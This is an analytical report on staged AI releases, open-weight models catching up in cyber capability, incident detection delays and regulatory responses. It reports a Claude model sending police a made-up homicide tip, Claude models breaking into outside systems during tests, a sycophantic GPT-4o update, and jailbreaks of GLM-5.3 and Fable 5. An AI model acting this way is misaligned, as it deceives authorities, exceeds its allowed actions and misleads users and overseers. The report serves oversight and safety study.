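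The estimate is a range because AISI used two kinds of test. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, the model performed about as well as the best closed models from February. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. AISI gives the longer tests less weight because it has only a few, and they lack some features of well-defended networks, such as people trying to stop the attack. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

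These results couldn't show how soon open models would match Mythos Preview, because they compared GLM-5.2 only with older models. Other evidence from July suggested the wait might be long. According to the US standards agency NIST, Moonshot's Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of result in none of 41 software tests, while the most capable models averaged 20.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only a few weeks later, on 14 August. Trusted partners got access first, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons. The weights were public by September.

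On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in showing that its caution was worthwhile.

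GLM-5.3 may not have been quite as capable as Mythos Preview. Barry and Lee calculated in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) that GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If they counted back from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

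Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer case. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model could complete AISI's hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and it is modestly better at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview. Kimi achieved this result even though Moonshot had deliberately reduced its ability to write working attack code before publishing the weights.

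| Tester | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Barry and Lee | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated network attacks | About 5 |
| Epoch AI | The best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
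| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 |

The five months for Kimi K3.1 Pro run from Mythos 5's release to the date Moonshot set for releasing the weights. Epoch AI published its general estimate in May 2026. The last row comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which put the model 93 days behind on 3 December and another open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Open-weight models seem to lag somewhat more in cybersecurity than in general ability, so people who plan computer defences around general test scores may expect open copies a little too early.

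The head start that began on 7 April therefore lasted about five months if GLM-5.3 ended it, and almost seven if Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Either way, it was shorter than the eight months Ee and Kraprayoon had projected in June from past trends.

### What did defenders do with the time?

Anthropic's public ledger tracks flaws the company has found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The security company VulnCheck published a harsh review of the entries, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). On 2 November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed. Another 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers but had no recorded fix, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). After seven months, about 4% of these flaws were listed as fixed, and only 15 of the fixes had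 appeared since early September.

The true share is probably higher. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 629 confirmed repairs among 5,087 flaws, or about 12%. If the two counts measure the same thing, the ledger gained more than 400 fixes in four weeks after gaining 15 in the previous eight. That looks more like delayed record-keeping than a sudden burst of repairs, and VulnCheck says Anthropic updates the ledger in large, infrequent batches.

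The ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, even though such repairs were much of Glasswing's purpose. Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing helped defenders find more than 10,000 flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Mythos Preview may have found many of these, but Epoch AI notes that spending on the search also rose sharply, and that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

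Finding flaws was easier than checking them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but manually reviewed only about 6,000. It began letting maintainers request reports directly and check them themselves. This moved the checking to people who often have little time for it, and some of the reports were wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. He concluded that 19 were not security flaws and rated six as minor. Curl is among the most carefully checked programs in the world, so other projects may benefit more from the service.

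A repair protects people only after they install it. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that a rushed repair can break working systems, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did at airports in 2024. Hospitals and water companies may also be unable to switch their machines off for long. A better AI model can't quickly remove these delays, because they have little to do with how good the AI is.

From 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers less time before it publishes the details of a flaw. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The reason is that AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026). The ledger contains some evidence of this, as the number of entries marked as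 duplicates rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November. If other defenders can find the same flaws within months, attackers probably can too.

A shorter deadline doesn't make maintainers work faster, however. If they miss it, attackers can read about a flaw that nobody has fixed.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Reports of attacks rose at about the time the head start ended. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recounts that by late October people had started to call the month "Black October" after a run of critical flaws in widely used software. He describes an increase in reported hacks over the previous few weeks and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. He says the trouble had so far affected only organisations that run large digital products. He relies on news reports rather than a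 count of attacks, so his account can't show how large the increase was.

The evidence that GLM-5.3 caused the rise is weak, although its weights came out at about the right time. GLM-5.2 had been available since June, and attackers could also try to get past the safeguards on closed models such as GPT-5.5. Defenders were also publishing far more patches than usual, and attackers can use a patch to find the weakness in unpatched copies. Some of the increase could come from journalists paying more attention to hacks.

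Few attackers seem to have used the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to the company and found evidence of real attacks on only two. This could mean that Glasswing worked and people repaired the flaws in time, or that most were never much use to attackers. To show that open models caused the rise, investigators would have to identify the model used in each of many attacks and compare the months before and after each release.

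### Who should get early access?

Ee and Kraprayoon support early access for defenders but think it isn't enough. They compare it to a lockdown, which gives people time to make and distribute a vaccine but doesn't cure anyone. A water company with two IT staff can't do much with a powerful model and free credits. It needs a tool that fits its own systems, and perhaps an engineer to install it on site. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which services to protect first, pay for such tools and send people to help. The United States already has a programme of more than $40 million to develop automatic repair tools for hospitals.

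OpenAI favours broader access with graduated safeguards and calls its approach "controlled acceleration". The most obvious reason for broader access is that so many organisations need protection. Anthropic's first partners were mostly large US firms, which already had some of the best security teams in the world, while a small hospital had no access and depended on its suppliers. OpenAI has also proposed extending its programme to defenders in allied democracies over time. But more accounts give attackers more chances to borrow, steal or buy one. Ee and Kraprayoon think that neither company has a concrete plan for helping the organisations that need it most.

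Limiting access also delays useful products and makes the developer's claims hard to check, since few outsiders can test the model. People without access have to rely on weaker or open models. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster than hospitals can.

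In early autumn Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have accelerated existing problems rather than caused a disaster. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. After the events of October he largely stood by this view, but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" may have been the wrong word.

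By the end of October there had been more hacks but no general disaster, which fits Lambert's view fairly well. But autumn doesn't clearly show what would have happened in April, because defenders had had five months to prepare. How much this matters depends on how much they repaired. If the number of repairs is as low as VulnCheck suggests, the software that attackers faced in September was about as vulnerable as it had been in April, and Lambert's inference is reasonable. If Glasswing's partners quietly repaired thousands of serious flaws, those repairs may be why the autumn wasn't worse. A critic who argues that Glasswing fixed almost nothing would find it hard to deny that weak models or luck helped keep the autumn mild.

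Microsoft, Cisco and the other partners could do a lot to settle this by publishing how many serious flaws they fixed between April and September and how quickly their customers installed the fixes.

### When does staging work?

A staged release gives defenders useful time when few rivals have comparable models, nobody has published the weights of one, and defenders can act before either condition changes. The head start ends once attackers get the capability without effective safeguards, for example through a competitor's careless release, open weights or theft. A developer can't promise defenders a fixed number of months because it doesn't control when its competitors release their models.

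GPT-5.5 weakened Anthropic's head start but did not end it, because it was less capable than the partners' version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI could still supervise its use. If OpenAI had published the weights in April, Glasswing's head start would have lasted about three weeks. Agreements between a few leading developers can therefore lengthen a head start, but only until a developer outside the agreement catches up. Given the lags measured in 2026, defenders should plan for a head start of about half a year.

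Half a year is enough for some defenders. If they need two months to get access, find a flaw and confirm it, and the maintainer then takes 90 days to repair it, users have one month left to install the repair. If the maintainer takes only 30 days, users have three months. Automatic browser updates can reach most users in either case. A hospital with old equipment may miss both deadlines. Such organisations would do better to use the time for measures that protect against undiscovered flaws, such as keeping important machines off the internet and practising how to restore systems from backups.

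Staged deployment helps very little with a capability that is already freely available, such as voice cloning. It should help more against biological weapons, because a few months may be long enough to make gene-synthesis companies check their customers.

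## How soon is a harm noticed, and can the system be withdrawn?

A developer that runs an AI model in its own data centres can usually withdraw it within a day or two of deciding to, but noticing a harm can take months. Releasing a new version to a small share of users first reduces the number of people harmed in the meantime, but it also makes rare harms slower to find because fewer people encounter them.

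### How much harm happens before anyone stops it?

We can work out this trade-off with a simple formula. Suppose people use a system N times a day, and a share f of that use goes to a new version. Each use of the new version causes harm with probability p, so it causes pNf harms a day. Each harm takes d days to show, and a share r of harms leads to a report. The developer recognises a problem after k reports, and then takes L days to stop the system.

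On average, k/r harms have to happen before k of them lead to a report. At pNf harms a day, this takes k/(r × pNf) days. The last report arrives d days after the use that caused it, and the developer needs L more days to act. The new version goes on causing harm during those d + L days, so:

- Harms before the stop = k/r + pNf(d + L)
- Days before the stop = k/(r × pNf) + d + L

In a made-up example, people use the system a billion times a day and one use in a million causes harm. One harm in a hundred leads to a report, and the developer needs 20 reports. Harms take 14 days to show, and stopping the system takes 3.

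| Share of use on the new version | Harms a day | Days before the stop | Harms before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 19 | 19,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 37 | 3,700 |
| 1% | 10 | 217 | 2,170 |

Releasing to 10% of users instead of everyone avoids 15,300 harms and takes 18 days longer. Releasing to 1% avoids only another 1,530 and takes a further 180 days. The reduction gets smaller because the developer needs 20 reports however slowly it releases the new version, and about 2,000 harms occur before 20 are reported.

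The developer can lower that number only by getting more of the harms reported or by acting on fewer reports. If one harm in ten led to a report, it would take 200 harms to produce 20 reports. In a full release, this would reduce the total only from 19,000 to 17,200, because most of the harm happens while the developer waits for the first cases to show. In a 1% release, it would reduce the total from 2,170 to 370 and the wait from 217 days to 37.

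A full release does the most damage when a harm takes a long time to show. If the harm in the example took a year to show instead of two weeks, a full release would cause 370,000 harms before the stop and a 1% release would cause 5,680. Growing dependence on an AI companion might be such a harm.

### Why a short trial can miss the problem

Few companies would hold a product at 1% of users for 217 days. Suppose the developer in the example runs a one-week trial at 1% instead. The trial covers 70 million uses and causes about 70 harms, which lead to 0.7 reports on average. Any report would arrive after the trial has ended, because the harms take two weeks to show.

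The developer sees nothing wrong in the trial and releases the new version to everyone. It then stops the system on day 26 instead of day 19, after the same 19,000 harms, so the trial has only delayed the harm by a week.

According to the statistical "rule of three", if an event doesn't happen in n independent uses, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. This is because an event with rate p has a roughly e^(−pn) chance of not happening in n uses, which falls to 5% when pn is about 3.

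The developer learns of harms only through reports, and only one harm in a hundred leads to a report. If 70 million uses produce no reports, even after two more weeks of waiting for late ones, the rate of harm could still be as high as 4.3 per million. That is more than four times the true rate in the example, and it would mean 4,300 harms a day after full release. If the developer could see every harm, 70 million uses without one would put the rate below about 0.043 per million.

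To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need 300 million uses without a report. A 1% release would take 30 days to reach that number, plus two weeks for the last harms to show. A 44-day trial is much more practical than a 217-day one, but it works only if the developer takes a single report seriously. A service with hundreds of millions of users constantly gets mistaken and unrelated complaints, so the example requires 20 reports. If staff could investigate each complaint well enough to act on one genuine report, a 1% release would end after 27 days and 270 harms.

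### What the formula leaves out

The figure of 2,000 harms is an average, and by chance alone the developer might get its twentieth report after anywhere from about 1,200 to 3,000 harms. The formula also assumes that each use carries the same risk and that harms happen independently. In practice, one person may find a way to misuse a model and post it online, which raises the harm rate after release.

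The trial users also have to resemble the people who will use the system later. A trial among business customers can't reveal a problem that affects only 14-year-olds. Somebody then has to connect the harm with the AI system, but a person who followed bad financial advice from a chatbot may blame the market instead. Somebody also has to notice that separate reports describe the same problem.

Most of these complications delay detection beyond what the formula predicts, but some speed it up. One shocking case in the newspapers can alert people to a harm as effectively as 20 reports, and some faults are obvious in the first minute.

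### Early adopters and people who don't have the system

When a technology spreads slowly, the first users find many of its problems before others adopt it, as in a staged release, though nobody has to plan it. If a few schools buy an AI tutor a year before the others, their teachers can warn colleagues elsewhere that pupils have stopped doing their own homework. If every school gets the same tutor in the same week, they all discover the problem at about the same time, and none can warn the others.

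Early adopters give an imperfect warning, because they tend to be keener and more skilled than later users. Existing digital channels have not eliminated early adopters completely, since business customers that keep an old version or decide the newest model costs too much can still learn from firms that adopt it first. But when a developer changes the default for hundreds of millions of people overnight, hardly any of them know someone who has already used the new version for a year.

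Releasing an update to everyone at once also leaves researchers without a comparison group. Suppose calls to mental health helplines rise by 10% in the month after a chatbot update. If only some of the chatbot's users have the update, researchers can check whether the extra calls come from those users. If everyone got it on the same day, researchers can only compare calls before and after the update, and exams or a frightening news story may have caused the rise.

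A developer can keep a comparison group by leaving a small random share of users on the old version for a few months. For example, if a service has 500 million users, 1% of them is 5 million people. If one in 10,000 people normally has a mental health crisis each month, we would expect about 500 crises a month in this group, give or take 22. If an update raised the rate by 10%, an equally large group with the update would have about 550. The developer could probably tell the difference after a month or two.

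The developer would still need to find out about the crises, most of which happen away from the service. And if the new version is safer than the old one, the comparison group is left with the less safe version for longer. Outside researchers can't set up a comparison group themselves, so they depend on the developer to do it and publish the results.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

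OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. For this update it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. The update also included several other changes that had each looked good in separate tests, but OpenAI thinks that combining them may have made the flattery worse.

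Before OpenAI released the update, automatic tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of ChatGPT users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the positive results from users over the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

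A larger trial with the same measures would probably have led to the same mistake and made people more confident in it. The formula depends on harm leading to complaints, but people who enjoyed the flattery rated the model higher. Testers had to look for the fault directly, and a few experienced people were a better guide to it than the users' ratings.

The release took about a day, from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched the early results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. This change removed much of the problem without retraining. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. Free users had it by Tuesday morning, and The Decoder (2025) reported that paying users would get it later that day.

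The whole episode therefore lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. That is an upper limit on how many people used the faulty version, since some of them didn't use ChatGPT on those days or used a different model. Nobody has a good count of how many were harmed.

OpenAI noticed so quickly because people could see the flattery in a single answer and complained about it. Five days would have been too short to learn whether anyone had left a job or stopped taking medicine because the model encouraged it. OpenAI hadn't actively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, so a doctor who noticed a change in a patient that week would have had no reason to connect it with ChatGPT.

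Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy to its release checks and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if users' ratings looked good. It also promised to announce even small updates, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. This would deliberately recreate a group of early adopters, although people who volunteer to test a chatbot may not resemble the people flattery harms most.

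### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and more than two months passed before anyone noticed. Anthropic had instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid it to submit forms.

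One of the pages described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area at the time, though the page contained no description of a suspect. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police learned of it 81 days after Claude sent it, and for the first 72 of those days Anthropic didn't know either. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's report gives 8 October as the date it told the police.

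Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that after Anthropic told the police about the tip, they found in their records that it had gone to spam and never reached a detective. This avoided wasting detectives' time, but it also meant that nobody read the tip. Even a detective who read it would probably have taken it for an ordinary anonymous message, since people send the police false tips too. Victims and bystanders can't report an AI incident if they can't tell that an AI was involved.

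Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair for one unread tip. The delay is more worrying than the damage, because the developer was running the test itself and had a record of what the model did. An ordinary customer whose agent sends a bad form may keep no record.

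### Searching the records

Anthropic had already had trouble finding incidents in its own records. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems because a set-up mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model read and did, and found three cases.

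That search missed some transcripts. The company came across them in August while it was collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They recorded a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for more than six months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. Anthropic published the result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the police tip.

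Spot checks are of little use for events this rare. Human staff could not read even a tenth of the 481 million transcripts, and a random tenth would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the four break-ins. Developers therefore have to rely on automatic searches, which find what somebody thought to look for. A search for break-ins can easily miss a polite but false message to the police.

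After the tip and similar cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works, according to Bot Mutiny. It also built tools that blocked all the known cases in testing. That is a reasonable first check, but the next incident may look different. Outsiders know about the tip only because Anthropic looked for it and disclosed it. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the company's openness and said the cases strengthened the argument for independent verification.

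### What incident databases record

Public databases collect reports of AI incidents from many companies, so they could help people notice that separate events are part of the same problem. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group the reports about one event into a single entry. Each entry gives the date, who allegedly developed and used the system, and who was harmed or nearly harmed.

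The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to search the news for relevant events and group the articles. The OECD counts an event as an incident if an AI system led to actual harm and as a hazard if it could plausibly have done so. A near miss can therefore be an incident in one database and a hazard in the other, so their totals are not directly comparable.

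Both databases rely heavily on the press, so they usually can't list an event before somebody makes it public. They could have listed the GPT-4o update within days, but the police tip didn't become public for at least 81 days, and the January break-in took more than seven months. Any average delay calculated from the databases will be too short, because it leaves out events that nobody has discovered yet.

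These delays make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month, and half become public within a month and the other half after a year. A chart would show about 50 incidents for the latest month and 100 for the same month a year earlier, even though nothing had improved. Analysts can avoid this mistake by comparing how many incidents from each month were public after the same length of time.

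The databases also can't show how likely a harm is, because they don't record how often people used each system. Twenty reports might come from a thousand uses or from a billion. A rise in the count might mean more harm, more use or more journalists covering AI. The databases are better for learning that a kind of harm has happened and for finding similar earlier cases.

Warning time would be easier to measure if companies gave separate dates for when an event happened, when they discovered it and when they told those affected. For the police tip, those dates show that only nine of the 81 days passed after Anthropic discovered the incident, so a legal reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only those nine days.

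### Withdrawing a hosted model

Once the developer of a hosted model knows about a problem, it can change the system prompt in hours, switch users back to an older model in about a day, or block one customer's access almost immediately.

Anthropic used the fastest of these in spring 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an Anthropic API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. An outsider tipped off Anthropic in April, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

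Cutting off access faster would have made almost no difference in this case, but noticing the harm a week earlier could have mattered a lot. The same was true of the police tip. Existing digital channels have made withdrawal much faster but have not sped up detection as much.

Fast withdrawal can still outweigh the danger of fast spread. The next table uses the earlier made-up figures and adds a product that spreads more slowly, with use rising steadily from zero to a billion uses a day over two years. It also compares withdrawal in 3 days with withdrawal in 180 days.

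| Harms before the stop | Withdrawal takes 3 days | Withdrawal takes 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the product on day one | 19,000 | 196,000 |
| Use rises steadily over two years | 3,500 | 42,000 |

A traditional product that spreads slowly and is hard to recall is in the bottom right, with 42,000 harms, and a hosted AI model is in the top left, with 19,000. So a hosted model can do less harm in total, even though it reaches everyone at once. But hospitals and regulators would find its harms harder to handle, because all 19,000 happen in 19 days, while the 42,000 are spread over about eight months.

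The worst combination is a product that reaches everyone at once and is slow to withdraw. Popular open-weight models come closest to it. Their developer can ask hosting companies to stop offering them, but it cannot withdraw private copies. If a tenth of the use in the example came from these copies, 100 harms a day would continue after the recall.

### Users who want the model back

Some users will oppose a withdrawal even when the developer can carry it out in a day. Users of GPT-4o objected when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers.

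In April, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the same model because it flattered people too much. The version that people wanted restored in August was not the faulty one from April. The two episodes show that a company that reacts to complaints can reverse good changes as well as bad ones. If a model slowly harmed a small minority while most people loved it, the loudest complaints would come after the company withdrew it.

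Some users are attached to a model for more than its style. OpenAI wrote after the April update that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was much less common a year earlier. Losing a model overnight may distress someone who talks to it every evening. A developer can reduce that harm by giving notice, but users then remain exposed for longer to whatever made the withdrawal necessary.

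Businesses depend on models in a more practical way. Anthropic normally gives API customers at least 60 days to move to a new model, but they might get no time in an emergency withdrawal. The developer could redirect customers' requests to another model, as Google did when it withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash, but customers might never have tested that model. Firms that keep a tested second model ready can cope with a sudden withdrawal, but in mid-2025 most firms on Azure used only one model.

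A developer's managers will also want stronger evidence before switching off a model if doing so would stop the work of thousands of companies. In the formula, they would wait for more than 20 reports, and at 1% reporting, about 100 more harms would occur for each extra report.

### Damage that a recall can't undo

CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 shows how little a quick withdrawal can achieve once the damage is done. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs on many companies' Windows computers and updates automatically. The faulty update did not involve AI, but AI systems can reach users through the same kind of channel. CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

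By then about 8.5 million computers had received it, an average of more than 100,000 a minute. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*). But many belonged to airlines, hospitals and other organisations that many people depended on, so even this small share caused trouble around the world.

The withdrawal kept more computers from crashing but didn't repair those that had. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction through the channel that had delivered the faulty file in minutes. Technicians had to go to these machines and delete the file by hand, which took days.

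A staged release would have helped far more here than in the example of the rare harm, because the fault was common and showed at once. The Stack reports that CrowdStrike had relied on an automatic checking program and had not tried this update on real machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a random 1% of its customers' computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company later promised more thorough testing and gave customers more control over when they receive such updates.

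AI agents could leave similar damage behind. If a faulty agent deletes a company's records or sends thousands of wrong invoices, switching it off doesn't restore the records or call back the invoices. The company needs backups and a log of what the agent did. Firms can limit the damage by having a new agent draft changes for a person to approve, at least until they have seen it work for a while.

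When harms take time to show, many cases appear only after the system is withdrawn. In the example of a full release, the developer stops the system on day 19, when only the harms from the first five days have appeared. The other 14,000 appear over the next two weeks, though some may still be preventable. If a chatbot has told people to take a medicine at a dose that causes damage after two weeks, a warning on day 19 would reach many of them in time. The developer of a hosted service often knows which accounts used the faulty version and can send that warning the same day.

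## Can regulators react in time?

Regulators can stop an online AI service within days if a law already gives them the power. New legal duties and final rulings on whether a company broke existing ones usually take years. Much of the harm from, for example, fake sexual images can therefore happen before even a fast regulator acts, while slower effects may leave time for ordinary legislation.

### How long did six responses take?

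The table shows the number of days from release, or from the start of wide use, to the first binding measure that restricted the system. A letter with questions counts as official action but not as a restriction.

| Case | Release or wide use | First official action | First binding restriction | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 30 November 2022 | 30 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 (privacy order) | 120 |
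| DeepSeek, Italy | 20 January 2025 | 28 January 2025 (questions) | 30 January 2025 (privacy order) | 10 |
| Grok images, Indonesia | 29 December 2025 | By 10 January 2026 | 10 January 2026 (block) | 12 |
| Grok images, UK | 29 December 2025 | 5 January 2026 (urgent contact) | None by 14 October 2026 | More than 289 |
| Grok images, EU | 29 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 (order to keep documents) | 2 December 2026 (ban on nudification apps) | 338 |
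| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US | 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 (export directive) | 3 |

The table covers only well-known cases in which somebody acted, and it can't include harms that no authority has noticed, so it probably makes regulators look faster than they usually are.

### Orders under existing powers

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily restricted OpenAI's use of personal data under the GDPR, the EU's 2016 privacy law. The order came four months after ChatGPT's release, but only ten days after a data breach at OpenAI on 20 March 2023. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The Garante has an urgent procedure that lets its president act before the other members meet. He issued the order on 30 March and they ratified it on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile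 2023* (2023).

On 11 April the authority listed nine demands and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet seven of them. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had added an explanation of how it used data for training, a form for objecting to that use and an age question at sign-up, according to Fortune (2023). Proper age verification was harder, so the authority asked for a plan by the end of May and allowed OpenAI until 30 September to start carrying it out.

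The same authority dealt with DeepSeek in ten days. It sent the Chinese company questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market, that the GDPR didn't apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian stores. The authority rejected the first two claims and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, as the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records. On the day of the order, the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores, but people who had already registered could still use the website. Other companies could also keep offering DeepSeek's model because its weights were public.

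The fastest order came from the US government, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for selected partners, Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a directive to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) published the log of a script that kept calling Fable 5 through the API. His access ended at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived.

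Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic spent the next two weeks training a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models were available again the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

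The US government didn't publish the directive or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government most likely used a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department had often used this power for chip sales to China, but never to cut off so many people.

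Both governments moved quickly because they could use laws passed years earlier. Those laws were not written with chatbots in mind, which limits what such orders can do. A privacy authority can act against a chatbot that mishandles personal data, but it would have a much weaker case against one that flatters vulnerable users.

### Three million images in eleven days

On 29 December 2025 the social network X showed its users a feature for altering photos with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to The Independent. Requests to undress women in photos surged two days later, after Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini.

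The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. It found that 65% were sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million, as The Decoder reports. The sample included 101 sexualised images that probably showed children, which suggests about 23,000 in total. Because that number is so small, sampling error alone gives the estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Some of the 3 million may have been legal, since the count includes people in bikinis.

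Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X urgently on 5 January. X limited Grok's image feature to paying users on 9 January and added further restrictions on 14 January, but Grok's separate app reportedly still undressed people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both lifted their blocks within about a month, after X promised better safeguards.

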